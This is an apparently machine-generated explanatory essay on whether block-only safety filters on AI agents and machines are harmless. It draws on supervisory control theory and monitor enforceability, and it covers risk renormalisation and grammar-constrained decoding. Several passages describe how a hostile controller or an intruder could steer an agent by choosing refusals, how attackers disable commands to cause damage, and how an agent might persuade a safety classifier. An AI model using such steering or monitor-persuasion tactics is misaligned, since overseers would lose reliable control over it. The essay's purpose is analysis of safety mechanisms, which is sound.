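# Steering an Agent by Blocking Its Actions, and Whether Block-Only Safety Filters Are Harmless

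## What is a block-only filter, and why is it thought harmless?

A block-only filter is a safety mechanism that can only allow or refuse the actions a system proposes. It cannot choose or carry out actions itself. Factory machines have such filters, as do many AI programs that edit files, send email and move money. A common view is that these filters can make a system less useful but cannot make it dangerous, because they only remove options. How far this is true depends on what happens after a refusal and on what counts as harm.

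An agent is any system, software or physical, that chooses actions one after another. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda from the AI company DeepMind, describes the usual formal model. At each timestep the agent takes an action, which may be as small as a keystroke, and receives an observation. A policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the history so far. One run of the agent produces a trajectory, the sequence of its actions and the resulting states. The filter intervenes after the agent chooses an action and before the action runs. It either allows the action, which then runs and changes the state, or blocks it, so that it does not run.

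A permission rule on a coding agent is about the simplest kind of filter. Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's computer, keeps lists of commands to deny, to ask the user about and to allow. It checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule for the same command. The program enforces these rules outside the language model, so instructions in a prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the program permits. The software company Docker gives its own agents the same three lists and also checks the deny rules first.

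Rules of this sort match the text of a command, so a rule against "git push" misses the same command written another way. A classifier looks at more than the wording. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier in which a second language model checks the agent's tool calls, the commands and requests through which the agent acts. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower pass then reasons about whatever the first one flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the tool calls, but Anthropic strips out the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

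The machine-shop version is older and much simpler. J. J. Keller's *Machine Guarding*, a compliance guide, defines an interlock as a guard that shuts off the power when opened. The machine then cannot start until the guard is back in place. The trade magazine ISHN gives the US workplace rule that revolving drums must be unable to turn unless their enclosure is in place. The proposed action is a start command from a worker or an automatic controller, and the interlock responds only to whether the guard is in place.

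### What can follow a block

After a block, one of four things happens: the run halts, time passes with no action while the world around the agent carries on, the agent proposes something else, or a fallback action runs in place of the blocked one, as when a car brakes because a steering command has failed a check. The first three outcomes are compatible with a block-only filter. A mechanism that triggers a fallback action is not block-only, because it or its designer has chosen what happens next.

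One product can respond to a block in all three ways. When the auto mode classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the refusal, the reason, and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Anthropic stops the model and hands over to a human, and the work waits for an answer. If the agent is running unattended and has no way to ask, the process ends. With manual approval, according to Anthropic, the agent keeps working if the user answers "No" with a comment, but a "No" without one in the main conversation stops the turn. Researchers make similar choices when they test filters; for example, *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) ends a run after three refused proposals from the same state.

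The literature on AI agents uses "guardrail" both for block-only filters and for mechanisms that do more than block. *From Shield to Target* (2026) defines a guardrail with two verdicts, allow and block, after which the agent "halts or replans". That is a block-only filter. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) covers monitors that block an action, rewrite it or escalate it. A monitor that rewrites actions is not block-only, because it supplies the action that runs. Escalation to a person is still block-only as long as the person can only approve or refuse. *DreamGuard* (2026) has a third verdict, "hold", which interrupts the action and triggers a conservative intervention. Whether that is block-only depends on what the intervention does. The same is true of an interlock that cuts the power and also applies a brake.

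Many filters send a written message with the refusal. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent receives written feedback and must either give up in plain text or propose a revised call, which the guardrail checks again. *StepGuard* (2026) returns a prompt to reconsider but keeps the guard's reasoning hidden. Neither filter chooses the agent's next action, so both count as block-only here. But a written explanation can influence an agent in ways that a bare refusal cannot, so a claim proved for bare refusals may not hold for refusals that come with advice.

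Whether blocking is harmless depends on what happens after the block. If the run halts, any damage comes from what it leaves half done. If time passes without an action, the damage depends on what happens around the agent in the meantime, so idling is more dangerous for a pilot than for a text editor. If the agent proposes something else, the outcome depends on that next choice. If the mechanism uses a fallback action, that action can do damage directly, so it needs a safety argument as well as the refusals.

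### Safety and liveness

Computer science distinguishes safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024), a blog post about a language for specifying software, takes its examples from a road junction. One safety property is that the north–south and east–west lights are never green together. A liveness property is that a red light eventually turns green. A light stuck on red violates this property, but a driver waiting at it can never be certain that it is broken and not merely slow.

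*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made this precise. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as the set of executions that meet a requirement. A property P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can bring back into P, so a violation happens at a definite point and can't be repaired. P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch can be continued into an execution in P, so the requirement can still be met whatever has happened so far. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "Finish the job without deleting anyone's files" combines a ban on deletion, which is safety, with a demand that the job finish, which is liveness.

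Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The light turns green within two minutes" is a safety property because after two minutes of red the violation is complete, and anyone timing the light can identify it.

A filter that recognises a forbidden action in time can prevent a safety violation by blocking that action. But refusing actions cannot make a good event happen, and a filter that refuses forever will defeat any liveness property that needs the agent to act. The software newsletter Computer Things gives the usual rule of thumb, which is not strictly true, that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property and never does anything good. Alpern and Schneider count freedom from deadlock, the condition in which a system can do nothing more, as a safety property, and a system can also violate a safety property by doing nothing until a deadline has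 passed.

### The case for refusing

The belief that it is safer to err by refusing has a respectable source in computer security. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published design principles for protecting information in computers, which Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduces for a university course. They advised designers to keep protection mechanisms small and simple, because a flaw that opens an unwanted path does not show up in normal use, so someone has to find it by reading the mechanism line by line. They also advised making access depend on explicit permission. A mistake in such a mechanism tends to result in access being refused when it should have been granted, which they called "a safe situation, since it will be quickly detected".

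A short list of deny rules or a switch on a machine guard fits this description well, because an auditor can read the whole thing. A classifier built on a language model does not fit, because an auditor can check its verdicts one at a time but cannot tell in advance from reading it what it will refuse. Saltzer and Schroeder also had a fairly narrow reason for calling a wrong refusal safe, which was that people notice it.

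Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, identifies a further underlying assumption, that the system's purpose is to use information. Someone who is refused a file knows as much as before, and no harm has been done. But software now also controls heating systems, cars and aircraft, where the refused request may be an attempt to take control of something that is going wrong. Massacci concludes that denying access may not be so safe in such systems, and that designers have little guidance on when it is.

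A second advantage of refusing is that it requires no knowledge of the right action. The interlock on a drum, for example, contains no information about what the drum is for. Leike and colleagues base their agenda on the related assumption that, for many tasks, it is easier to judge an outcome than to produce the behaviour that leads to it. A filter gets only part of that benefit because it must judge an action before any outcome exists. Leike and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty that people who train a filter have to understand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes, and may need help from other AI systems in some domains.

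The same paper gives an early statement of an argument, based on incentives, for blocking actions rather than penalising them. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much numerical reward as it can over time. A designer can attach a large penalty to a forbidden action, but later rewards can outweigh it. If the action carries a penalty of 100 points but opens a loophole that yields 150, the agent gains 50 points by taking it. An agent with a faulty model of the world may take the action even if the loophole yields nothing, because it overestimates the later reward. A block prevents the action however large the later reward would be. The argument is a good one, provided that the filter recognises the action, but it doesn't address what the agent does instead.

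Recent measurements also support blocking in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions where one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers might have taken more care on their own projects, but the gap is very large. Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026.

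The assumption that such filters are harmless is built into how engineers score them. In its earlier account of auto mode, Anthropic uses the share of harmless actions blocked to measure remaining friction, and the share of dangerous actions let through to measure remaining risk. On this accounting, a wrong refusal "costs a single retry". That is probably true of most coding work, but it is an empirical claim about what agents do next, and the definition of a filter doesn't guarantee it.

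### Where bad blocks come from

Wrong refusals most commonly come from an honest filter making mistakes. Auto mode's full pipeline blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 real ones from Anthropic's staff. That rate is low, but the chance of at least one error grows with session length. If errors were independent, a session with 200 harmless calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one wrong refusal. Errors are also more likely on some calls than others. The error analysis in *StepGuard* found that the guard model can give too much weight to a tool's sensitivity and too little to whether the user authorised the action. Such errors would most affect legitimate uses of powerful tools, such as the ones an operator reaches for in an emergency.

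An outsider can also provoke refusals. Software agents read web pages, emails and files written by strangers, and *What Can Be Enforced?* assumes that such content can steer what an agent proposes. *From Shield to Target* treats the guardrail itself as a target for denial-of-service attacks. In these cases, the attacker doesn't change the filter's settings and influences its refusals only indirectly.

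The remaining possibility is a filter under hostile control. Whoever writes the rules decides what the filter refuses, and users can't always change those rules. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, users cannot undo a deny rule that administrators have set centrally. An intruder with administrator access, or a filter model with aims of its own, could steer the agent by choosing refusals so that the actions still allowed lead where the controller wants. This is the most demanding case for theory, because a hostile controller can produce any pattern of refusals that an honest error or an outsider could. A guarantee that holds under hostile control therefore also covers those cases, as long as the agent and its surroundings stay the same.

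"Harmless" can mean three things, and a filter may be harmless in one sense but not in another. It can mean that refusals never add a new bad trajectory, a harmful course of events that was impossible without the filter. It can also mean that they never make an existing bad trajectory more likely, or that they never stop something that had to happen. Suppose an agent runs on a server whose disk is filling up, and it can clear a cache, compress old logs or delete the only backup. If the filter refuses to let it clear the cache, deleting the backup is not a new bad trajectory, because the agent could have done that anyway. But if the filter also refuses to let it compress the logs, deleting the backup is the only option left and may become more likely. If the filter blocks all three actions, the backup survives, but the disk fills and the services that depend on it go down.

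## When is it true that a refusal can do no harm?

Under certain assumptions, a block-only filter never makes a new bad trajectory possible. The proof is a few lines long and comes from supervisory control theory, a branch of engineering that studies how to keep a machine within bounds by disabling some of its actions.

The theory treats a system, called the plant, as a source of events, such as a valve opening, a part arriving or a motor failing. A supervisor is a device that watches these events and, after each one, disables some of those that could come next. It can disable controllable events, such as a start command, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a motor failure. A supervisor cannot make an event happen, so it is a block-only filter. For an AI agent, the plant is the agent together with its surroundings, the controllable events are the actions that pass through the filter, and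 all other events are uncontrollable.

### The proof

A history is the sequence of events so far. Lin, Thuijsman and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesis of Successful Actuator Attackers on Supervisors*, define what can happen under a supervisor with three rules:

1. The empty history is possible.
2. If a history h is possible, the supervisor allows event e after h, and the plant can produce e after h, then h followed by e is possible.
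3. No other history is possible.

Now take two supervisors for the same plant, one strict and one loose. Let S(h) be the set of events that the strict one allows after history h, and L(h) the set that the loose one allows. Suppose that S(h) ⊆ L(h) for every history h, so that the strict supervisor never allows an event that the loose one would refuse at the same point. Then every history that is possible under the strict supervisor is also possible under the loose one. The proof is by induction on the length of the history:

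1. The empty history is possible under both supervisors.
2. Assume that the claim holds for histories of n events. Take any history of n + 1 events that is possible under the strict supervisor. It consists of a history h of n events and one more event, e.
3. By the definition, h is possible under the strict supervisor, e is in S(h), and the plant can produce e after h.
4. By the assumption in step 2, h is possible under the loose supervisor too. Since S(h) ⊆ L(h), the loose supervisor also allows e. The plant is the same, so it can still produce e.
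5. So h followed by e is possible under the loose supervisor, and the claim holds for n + 1 events. It therefore holds for every length.

In these models the history determines the state, so the plant can reach a state under the strict supervisor only if it could also reach it under the loose one. The loose supervisor can allow everything, which is the same as having no filter, so adding a filter never makes a new bad state reachable. The proof doesn't depend on the reasons for the refusals, so it covers mistaken and hostile refusals as well as sensible ones.

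The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. Suppose the agent on the server with the filling disk takes two different actions from three options: clearing a cache, compressing old logs and deleting the only backup. Four of the six possible sequences include deleting the backup. If a filter blocks clearing the cache, two sequences remain, and both include deleting the backup. The guarantee still holds, because both sequences were possible without the filter.

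The condition also has to hold after every history. Suppose a filter refuses a command and then hands the session to a person, who approves something the filter would have blocked. The proof does not cover this arrangement, because it is stricter at one moment and looser at the next.

### What a monitor can enforce

Computer security has a closely related result about monitors, which check each step of a program before that step runs. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out what a monitor can enforce if its only response to a forbidden step is to terminate the program. Such a monitor observes one run at a time, so the policy must be a test that each run passes or fails by itself. The monitor must stop a run that breaks the policy now, even if the run would have corrected the violation later, because the program might end before then. It must also reject any bad run after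 a finite number of steps. Schneider showed that any policy that fits these limits is a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties.

So ruling out extra runs never violates a policy that such a monitor can enforce, which is the subset result stated in terms of policies. Engineers can also run several of these monitors together, and the program will comply with all their policies. But Schneider warned that a policy stricter than necessary can have "significant adverse consequences", and the strictest possible policy forbids every run.

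In one of Schneider's examples, the only thing a seller may do after a customer pays is deliver the service. A monitor can enforce this rule, but a seller who takes the money and then does nothing also complies. A guarantee that the customer gets the service is not a safety property, so no halting monitor can enforce it.

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. Suppose the policy is that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a shared resource. Like any requirement with a deadline, this is a safety property, but the monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot keep time from passing. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program, since a halted program takes no steps. The policy then holds as written, although the person waiting still doesn't get the resource.

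Schneider also considered monitors that refuse an action and let the program try another, as most filters on AI agents do. A monitor that may either halt the program or notify it and let it continue can enforce exactly the same policies as before, but one that must always let it continue can enforce fewer. For example, it can't enforce the limit on program steps, because each further attempt uses up a step and only halting prevents the violation.

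*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock or an administrator's change to someone's permissions. One example policy forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed. Another policy requires a delivery within three time units of each request. After a request and three ticks without a delivery, the run still complies. The fourth tick breaks the policy, and the monitor cannot prevent it.

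Basin and colleagues proved that a monitor can enforce a policy exactly when three conditions hold: every violation comes from an action the monitor could have prevented, a computer can decide whether a finite run can still comply, and the empty run complies. They also describe a version in which the system asks permission before each controllable action and tries an alternative if refused, which is how many agent filters work.

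### Monitors that drop or insert actions

*More Enforceable Security Policies*, by Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, introduced the suppression automaton, the closest formal model of a block-only filter that lets the agent carry on. It drops individual actions from a program's output without ending the program. If the program might produce any sequence of actions, and the monitor has to leave compliant runs untouched, dropping actions enforces only safety properties, as halting does. Dropping actions can enforce more properties if the designer knows in advance which sequences the program can produce.

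In their example, every run of a program acquires a resource, uses it at most twice and releases it. The operator then finds that the system can handle only one use per run. A monitor that halts the program at the second use leaves the resource locked, but one that drops the second use lets the program continue and release the resource. This refusal has a good result only because the program carries on as if nothing had happened. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that a program may be unable to continue properly if, for instance, the dropped action was meant to read an input. They say that in practice the monitor needs a way to signal the program so that the program can recover. A program that changes course after such a signal no longer follows the fixed sequences the example depends on.

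Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later studied edit automata, which are monitors that can insert actions as well as drop them. Their 2005 paper *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* showed that edit automata can enforce renewal properties. A property is a renewal property if the endless runs that comply with it are exactly those with infinitely many points at which the run so far complies. All safety properties and some liveness properties are renewal properties.

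The monitor enforces such a property by holding back the program's actions while the program continues as if they had run. It releases the actions once the whole sequence is acceptable. One of their examples is a rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds everything back until the program requests the audit. If the program never does, none of its actions take effect, and the rule is still satisfied.

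This method cannot enforce the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens, unless there is only one resource, because the program may always have some resource open. It also fails for actions that the monitor cannot fake. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email, where a monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. Many of the actions people most want to control in AI agents, such as sending email and paying bills, are of this kind. The subset proof does not cover monitors that insert actions, because an inserted action may produce a history that was impossible without the monitor.

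All these results assume that doing nothing is acceptable. Bauer and colleagues state directly that "it will always be okay not to run the program in question." Basin and colleagues include this assumption among their conditions for enforceability. Massacci objects to denying access by default because software now controls cars and aircraft, and the same objection applies to this assumption.

### Attackers who disable commands

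Because of the subset result, researchers have left a class of attacks out of their analysis. Carvalho, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Detection and Mitigation of Classes of Attacks in Supervisory Control Systems*, consider an intruder on the network that connects a supervisor to its plant. The intruder can enable a command that the supervisor has disabled, disable one that the supervisor has enabled, erase a sensor reading or insert a false one. The researchers define damage as the plant reaching one of a list of unsafe states.

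Carvalho and colleagues deal with the disabling of commands in a single paragraph. When an intruder disables commands, the plant can carry out only those that both the supervisor and the intruder allow. This can only remove possible behaviours, so no unsafe state becomes reachable. They grant that the plant may get stuck, even if the original supervisor was nonblocking, meaning that the plant could always still reach a completed state. They add that getting the plant stuck is the only reason to mount such an attack. They set these attacks aside because disabling commands cannot violate safety as the list defines it.

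The reasoning is correct under that definition of damage. But the paper opens with aircraft electronics and power grids as examples of systems that need protection, and in both an operator may urgently need a command to go through. Carvalho and colleagues are more careful about false and missing sensor readings, for which they require a separate test for deadlock. The subset proof does not cover those attacks anyway, because a supervisor that has missed an event may allow a command it would otherwise have disabled, so the set of allowed events can grow.

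Their defence against the other attacks is also a very large refusal. Once a detector is certain that an attack has taken place, the supervisor permanently disables every controllable event. They call this putting "safety first" and leave the problem of the plant getting stuck to future work. An intruder caught enabling one of these events therefore causes the supervisor to disable them all.

The defence can also fail to prevent damage, as one of Carvalho and colleagues' examples shows. The plant moves from state 2 to state 3 on a controllable command, and from state 3 to the unsafe state 4 on an uncontrollable event. The supervisor normally keeps the plant safe by disabling the command in state 2. When an intruder enables it, the plant moves to state 3. The detector recognises the attack at once and the supervisor disables everything it can, but the uncontrollable event still takes the plant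 to state 4. Refusing everything added no new danger, but it came too late to remove the existing danger. Carvalho and colleagues prove that the defence works only if the detector always recognises the attack while a controllable event still lies between the plant and the unsafe state.

Lin and colleagues study a stronger attacker, who can both enable and disable commands. The supervisor halts the system as soon as an attack is certain, so the attacker must cause damage by the moment of discovery. The supervisor permits none of the damaging sequences, so by the subset proof, an attacker who only disables commands can never produce one.

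Still, Lin and colleagues say that in many cases an attacker must disable commands to succeed, because the attacker sees only some of what happens in the plant. For example, suppose a pump breaks if it runs while its tank is empty. The attacker can switch the pump on against the supervisor's orders but cannot see whether the tank has been filling. If the tank is full, switching on the pump does no damage and reveals the attack. So the attacker first disables the command that fills the tank, which keeps it empty, and then switches on the pump. Disabling the fill command does no damage by itself, but without it the attacker could not be sure that the pump would break.

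Lin and colleagues also prove that if the supervisor can disable only events it observes, and the attacker can interfere only with events the attacker observes, then any attacker that can succeed can do so by enabling events alone. In the pump example, such an attacker would see whether the tank had been filling and could wait for a run in which it had not. The result matters for AI agents because an intruder with administrator access may be able to lift rules as well as add them, and the guarantee for pure refusals does not cover that intruder.

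Disabling is also hard to detect. In this model, a supervisor that sees no event after enabling a command cannot tell whether an attacker has disabled the command or the plant is about to carry it out. This is true even if the plant is permanently stuck. So Saltzer and Schroeder's reason for calling a mistaken refusal safe, that people would notice it quickly, doesn't apply here.

### The four assumptions

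The argument that refusals are harmless needs four assumptions, and dropping any one of them breaks the conclusion:

- Harm means reaching a listed state. If harm also includes a failure to do something necessary, a filter that refuses to let an agent send a fire alarm does harm without adding any state to those the plant can reach.
- The agent and its surroundings do not react to the block. If they do, an agent that would never otherwise have touched the firewall may switch it off after a refusal, which is a new trajectory.
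- Waiting is safe. If a tank will overflow unless the agent opens a drain, refusing the command to open it causes a flood.
- Possibility matters and probability does not. If probability matters, refusing the safe ways to free disk space can make an agent more likely to delete the backup.

Adding more bad states to the list will not always fix the first assumption, because some harms can't be identified from any single run. Schneider's example is information flow. Suppose that two variables, x and y, can take any combination of values, so that someone who sees y learns nothing about x. If a monitor blocks every run in which they differ, y reveals x, even though every remaining run was possible before. Similarly, if a company's filter refuses emails to a certain rival only during merger talks, it could reveal the talks to anyone who notices the silence, even though it has only removed trajectories.

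The assumption about reactions rules out more than it seems to. Consider an agent that always clears the cache when the disk fills up, and deletes the backup only if it cannot clear the cache. A filter that blocks it from clearing the cache will cause it to delete the backup, which it would never do otherwise. The proof avoids this problem by counting as possible everything the agent is able to do, whether or not it would ever choose to. That makes sense for a machine with a short list of movements. But an AI agent that can run any command on a computer can do almost anything there, including erasing the disk. Nearly every bad state is already reachable without a filter, so a guarantee that the filter makes no new ones reachable is of little use.

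The proof also fails if the agent receives a message saying that its action was refused. That message is an event that an unfiltered agent never receives, so any history containing it is new. An engineer can restore the proof by leaving the message out of the history, but only if the message has no effect on what the agent and its surroundings can do next.

The assumption about waiting is implicit in how these models treat time, because an allowed event never has to happen. In the tank example, the run in which the agent never opens the drain counts as possible even without a filter, so the flood is already among the reachable states. The proof still holds, but only because the original system counts as unsafe in the model. An engineer who knows that the agent always opens the drain in time would call that system safe and say that the filter caused the flood. Carvalho and colleagues assume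 that every state the plant can reach under its original supervisor is safe. In their model, this means that the plant must stay safe however long an enabled command is delayed, which rules out systems that depend on a timely command.

The last assumption also appears in Lin and colleagues' definition of a successful attack. They call it "possibilistic" because it requires only that the attacker could cause damage in some run, with no guarantee for any particular one. They note that even when enabling alone is enough to make an attack possible, an attacker who also disables permitted commands may have a higher chance of success in a single run.

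## Can blocking safe actions make a harmful one more likely?

Yes, if an agent tries something else after each refusal, blocking its safer options makes it take the riskier ones more often. This can happen even when the subset proof holds and the filter makes no new harm possible.

In the simplest model of trying again, the agent picks each action at random with fixed probabilities, and if the filter refuses it, the agent redraws from the same probabilities until the filter allows something. Let b be the total probability of the actions that the filter blocks at this point. An allowed action with probability p can be picked on the first draw with probability p, on the second with probability b × p, on the third with probability b² × p, and so on. The sum p(1 + b + b² + …) equals p/(1 − b), so the filter divides the probability of every allowed action by 1 − b. This is called renormalisation,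 and it keeps the remaining probabilities in the same proportions while making them add up to 1 again.

Kumar and Garg (2001) use this rule in supervisory control theory in *Control of stochastic discrete event systems modeled by probabilistic languages*, where disabling an event reduces its probability to zero and raises the others proportionately. Fahim, Oliveira and Meira-Góes (2025), in *Enhancing sensor attack detection in supervisory control systems modeled by probabilistic automata*, apply it to two cars on a road. When the cars are one unit apart, the gap closes with probability 0.1, causing a crash, widens with probability 0.1 and stays the same with probability 0.8. If the supervisor stops the rear car from closing the gap, the probability that the gap widens rises to 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111, and the probability that it stays the same rises to about 0.889. Renormalisation is beneficial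 in this case because the blocked event was the crash.

### When a block raises the risk

Let H be the chance that a run ends in harm without the filter. Let H_B be the average chance of harm after the actions that the filter blocks, weighted by how often the agent picks them, and let H_A be the same average for the actions it allows. Assume that the filter acts only at this step, so that each action is as dangerous as it was before. Then:

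1. Without the filter, the agent picks a blockable action with probability b and any other with probability 1 − b, so H = b·H_B + (1 − b)·H_A.
2. With the filter, the agent always ends up taking an allowed action, and the allowed actions keep their proportions. The new risk is therefore H_A.
3. Rearranging the equation in step 1 gives H_A = (H − b·H_B)/(1 − b).
4. Subtracting H gives the change in risk: b(H − H_B)/(1 − b).

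Since b and 1 − b are both positive, the sign depends only on H − H_B. Blocking raises the risk exactly when the blocked actions were safer than the agent's average, and lowers it when they were more dangerous. For example, blocking an action with a 20% chance of harm raises the risk if the agent's average is 30%. If the filter's refusals are unrelated to risk, they leave it unchanged on average.

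Suppose a delivery robot takes route A 70% of the time, with a 1% chance of harm, and route B 30% of the time, with a 10% chance. Its overall risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%. If a filter blocks route A, the robot takes route B every time, and its risk rises to 10%. This matches the formula, which gives an increase of 0.7 × (3.7% − 1%)/0.3 = 6.3 percentage points. The filter adds no new harmful option, since route B was always open. An auditor who read the filter's log might also find nothing wrong, because route A does carry some risk. If the filter had blocked route B instead, the risk would have fallen to 1%.

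H_B cannot be less than zero, so the new risk cannot exceed H/(1 − b), and a filter that rarely blocks anything can raise the risk only slightly at any one step. A filter that blocks 0.4% of proposals at one step, the rate at which auto mode refused harmless calls, can multiply the risk there by at most 1.004. These factors multiply across steps, so over 200 steps the limit is 1/0.996²⁰⁰, or about 2.2. The risk would rise that far only if every blocked action led away from harm, which is unlikely for honest mistakes. But an average of 0.4% can include a few situations in which the filter refuses almost everything, and in those the limit is far higher.

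### A blocker that plans ahead

Blocking an action at one step changes which situations the agent meets later. To find the worst that a filter could do over a whole run, we can treat the blocker as the player in a Markov decision process, the standard model of making a series of choices in a partly random world. The agent is usually the player in this model, but here its habits are part of the world. In each state, the blocker picks which actions to allow, and must include at least one that the agent might propose.

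Let W(s) be the highest chance of eventual harm that the blocker can bring about from state s. It is 1 if the harm has already happened and 0 if the run has ended safely. For each action a, let Q(s, a) be the average of W over the states that a might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Write p(a | s) for the probability that the agent proposes a in state s. In every state where the run is still going,

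W(s) = max over allowed sets S of [Σ p(a | s)·Q(s, a)] / [Σ p(a | s)], with both sums over the actions a in S.

For runs of limited length, anyone who knows the agent's probabilities can compute W by working backwards from the last step. The fraction is a weighted average of the Q values in the allowed set, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. The blocker therefore does best by allowing only the most dangerous action, and the recursion becomes

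W(s) = max of Q(s, a) over all actions a with p(a | s) > 0.

The agent's probabilities no longer matter, as long as they are not zero. A blocker with unlimited refusals is as powerful as someone who picks directly from all the actions the agent might propose, so a strong preference for safe actions gives the agent no protection.

By the same reasoning, if the surroundings respond deterministically, a blocker can force any single trajectory to which the agent gives positive probability, and no other. At each step, it refuses everything except the next action on that trajectory. If the agent proposes that action with probability p, the blocker will get it eventually with probability 1, after 1/p proposals on average. A trajectory to which the agent gives zero probability contains an action the agent never proposes at that point, so refusals cannot produce it. If the surroundings respond at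 random, the blocker still controls only the actions, so it gets a particular trajectory only when the responses match those in the trajectory.

If an agent works for ten steps and has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of deleting the only backup, it deletes the backup in about 1% of runs without a filter. A filter that refuses every other action makes the agent delete the backup at the first step of every run, after 1,000 proposals on average. Few real systems would allow that many refusals, and limiting them removes much of the filter's power to force the deletion.

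A blocker can also refuse at random. Deng, Yang and Qiu (2018), in *Supervisory Control of Probabilistic Discrete Event Systems under Partial Observation*, credit Lawford and Wonham with showing that supervisors which disable events at random can produce far more patterns of behaviour than supervisors with fixed rules. Pantelic, Postma and Lawford (2009), in *Probabilistic Supervisory Control of Probabilistic Discrete Event Systems*, worked out exactly when such a supervisor can make a system match a given set of probabilities. To make the delivery robot use each route half the time, the blocker refuses route A on four proposals out of seven and always allows route B, which raises the risk from 3.7% to 5.5%. Random refusals never do more harm than the most harmful fixed pattern, but they could be harder to recognise as hostile, because the robot still uses route A often and the filter only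 seems unreliable.

### Refusing one token at a time

Language models provide an example of a filter applied at each step of a long output. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Developers often need the output to follow a strict format, such as valid program code. In grammar-constrained decoding, the software masks every token that cannot lead to a valid text by setting its probability to zero, then renormalises the rest. Every finished text is then valid, but *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that masking can badly distort how often the model produces each valid text.

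In one example, the user asks Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a string of 0s and 1s that ends with a 1. Without constraints, the model gets this right about 90% of the time. The researchers then impose a grammar that accepts only five-digit strings, and 00000 is the only accepted string that starts with 0. Under masking, the share of strings ending in 1 drops to 30%. The model starts with 0 about as often as with 1, and the mask allows both because both can lead to a valid string. But once the model has written a 0, the mask leaves 00000 as the only possible string, which the model would almost never have chosen on its own.

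To get the proportions right, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing from that token without a mask, would finish with a valid text. Park and colleagues call this chance expected future grammaticality. Masking replaces it with 1 whenever it is above zero, so a token that would rarely lead to a valid text gets the same weight as one that always would.

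*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) simplifies the example further, using a model that assigns equal probability to all binary strings. The grammar accepts 17 five-digit strings, so each should have probability 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

Suppose that 00000 is the one harmful string, and that the filter fails to recognise it but wrongly refuses the other 15 strings that start with 0. Without a filter, the model produces the harmful string with probability 1/32. If the filter judges whole strings and the model starts again after each refusal, the risk rises to 1/17, as the formula predicts for b = 15/32 and H_B = 0. If the filter judges one digit at a time and the model cannot go back, the risk rises to 1/2. The filter accepts the same strings in both cases, but the risk is much higher in the second because the model commits to an opening before the filter refuses the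 harmless ways to continue. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes the same problem in constrained generation, which keeps to an opening even if the most probable texts that begin that way are errors.

A filter on an agent's tool calls also works one step at a time, and the agent often cannot undo steps it has already taken. A filter that reviews the whole plan before any of it runs avoids this problem if the agent then follows the plan.

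Researchers have looked for ways to correct the distortion in text. One exact method is to have the model write a complete text and start again if it is invalid, but this is very slow when few texts are valid. Park and colleagues proposed an algorithm that records the dead ends in earlier samples and lowers the weights accordingly. It converges on the right proportions, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that it can take thousands of samples to start converging. *GrammarRL* (2026) still describes the exact calculation as generally impractical.

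### Blocking on a good forecast

Blocking lowers the risk if the filter can tell which actions tend to end badly. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter for language models. It forecasts V, the probability that the finished response will be safe if the model continues from the current text without a filter, and refuses any token that would bring V below a threshold, c. After a refusal, the model draws again from the same probabilities, so the probabilities of the allowed tokens are renormalised exactly. In the experiments, if 40 candidates in a row failed, the method chose the one with the highest V, so it was no longer strictly block-only. This was rare except at the strictest setting on one dataset.

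Their main theorem states that if the forecast is exact and at least one token always passes, the filtered model's expected safety is at least as high as the unfiltered model's, for every prompt. The risk formula explains the result for a single token. Every blocked token has a forecast below c and every allowed token has one of at least c, so the blocked tokens are riskier than average. For a whole response, the proof works backwards from the last token. If filtering does no harm from the next token onwards, it does no harm from this one either, because it moves the model towards tokens with better forecasts, and later filtering leaves the outcome at least as safe as forecast. The proof also shows that once the filtered model has written its first token, its chance of finishing safely never drops below c. Masking for grammar has no such guarantee, because the mask depends only on whether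 a good ending is possible, whereas V measures how likely it is.

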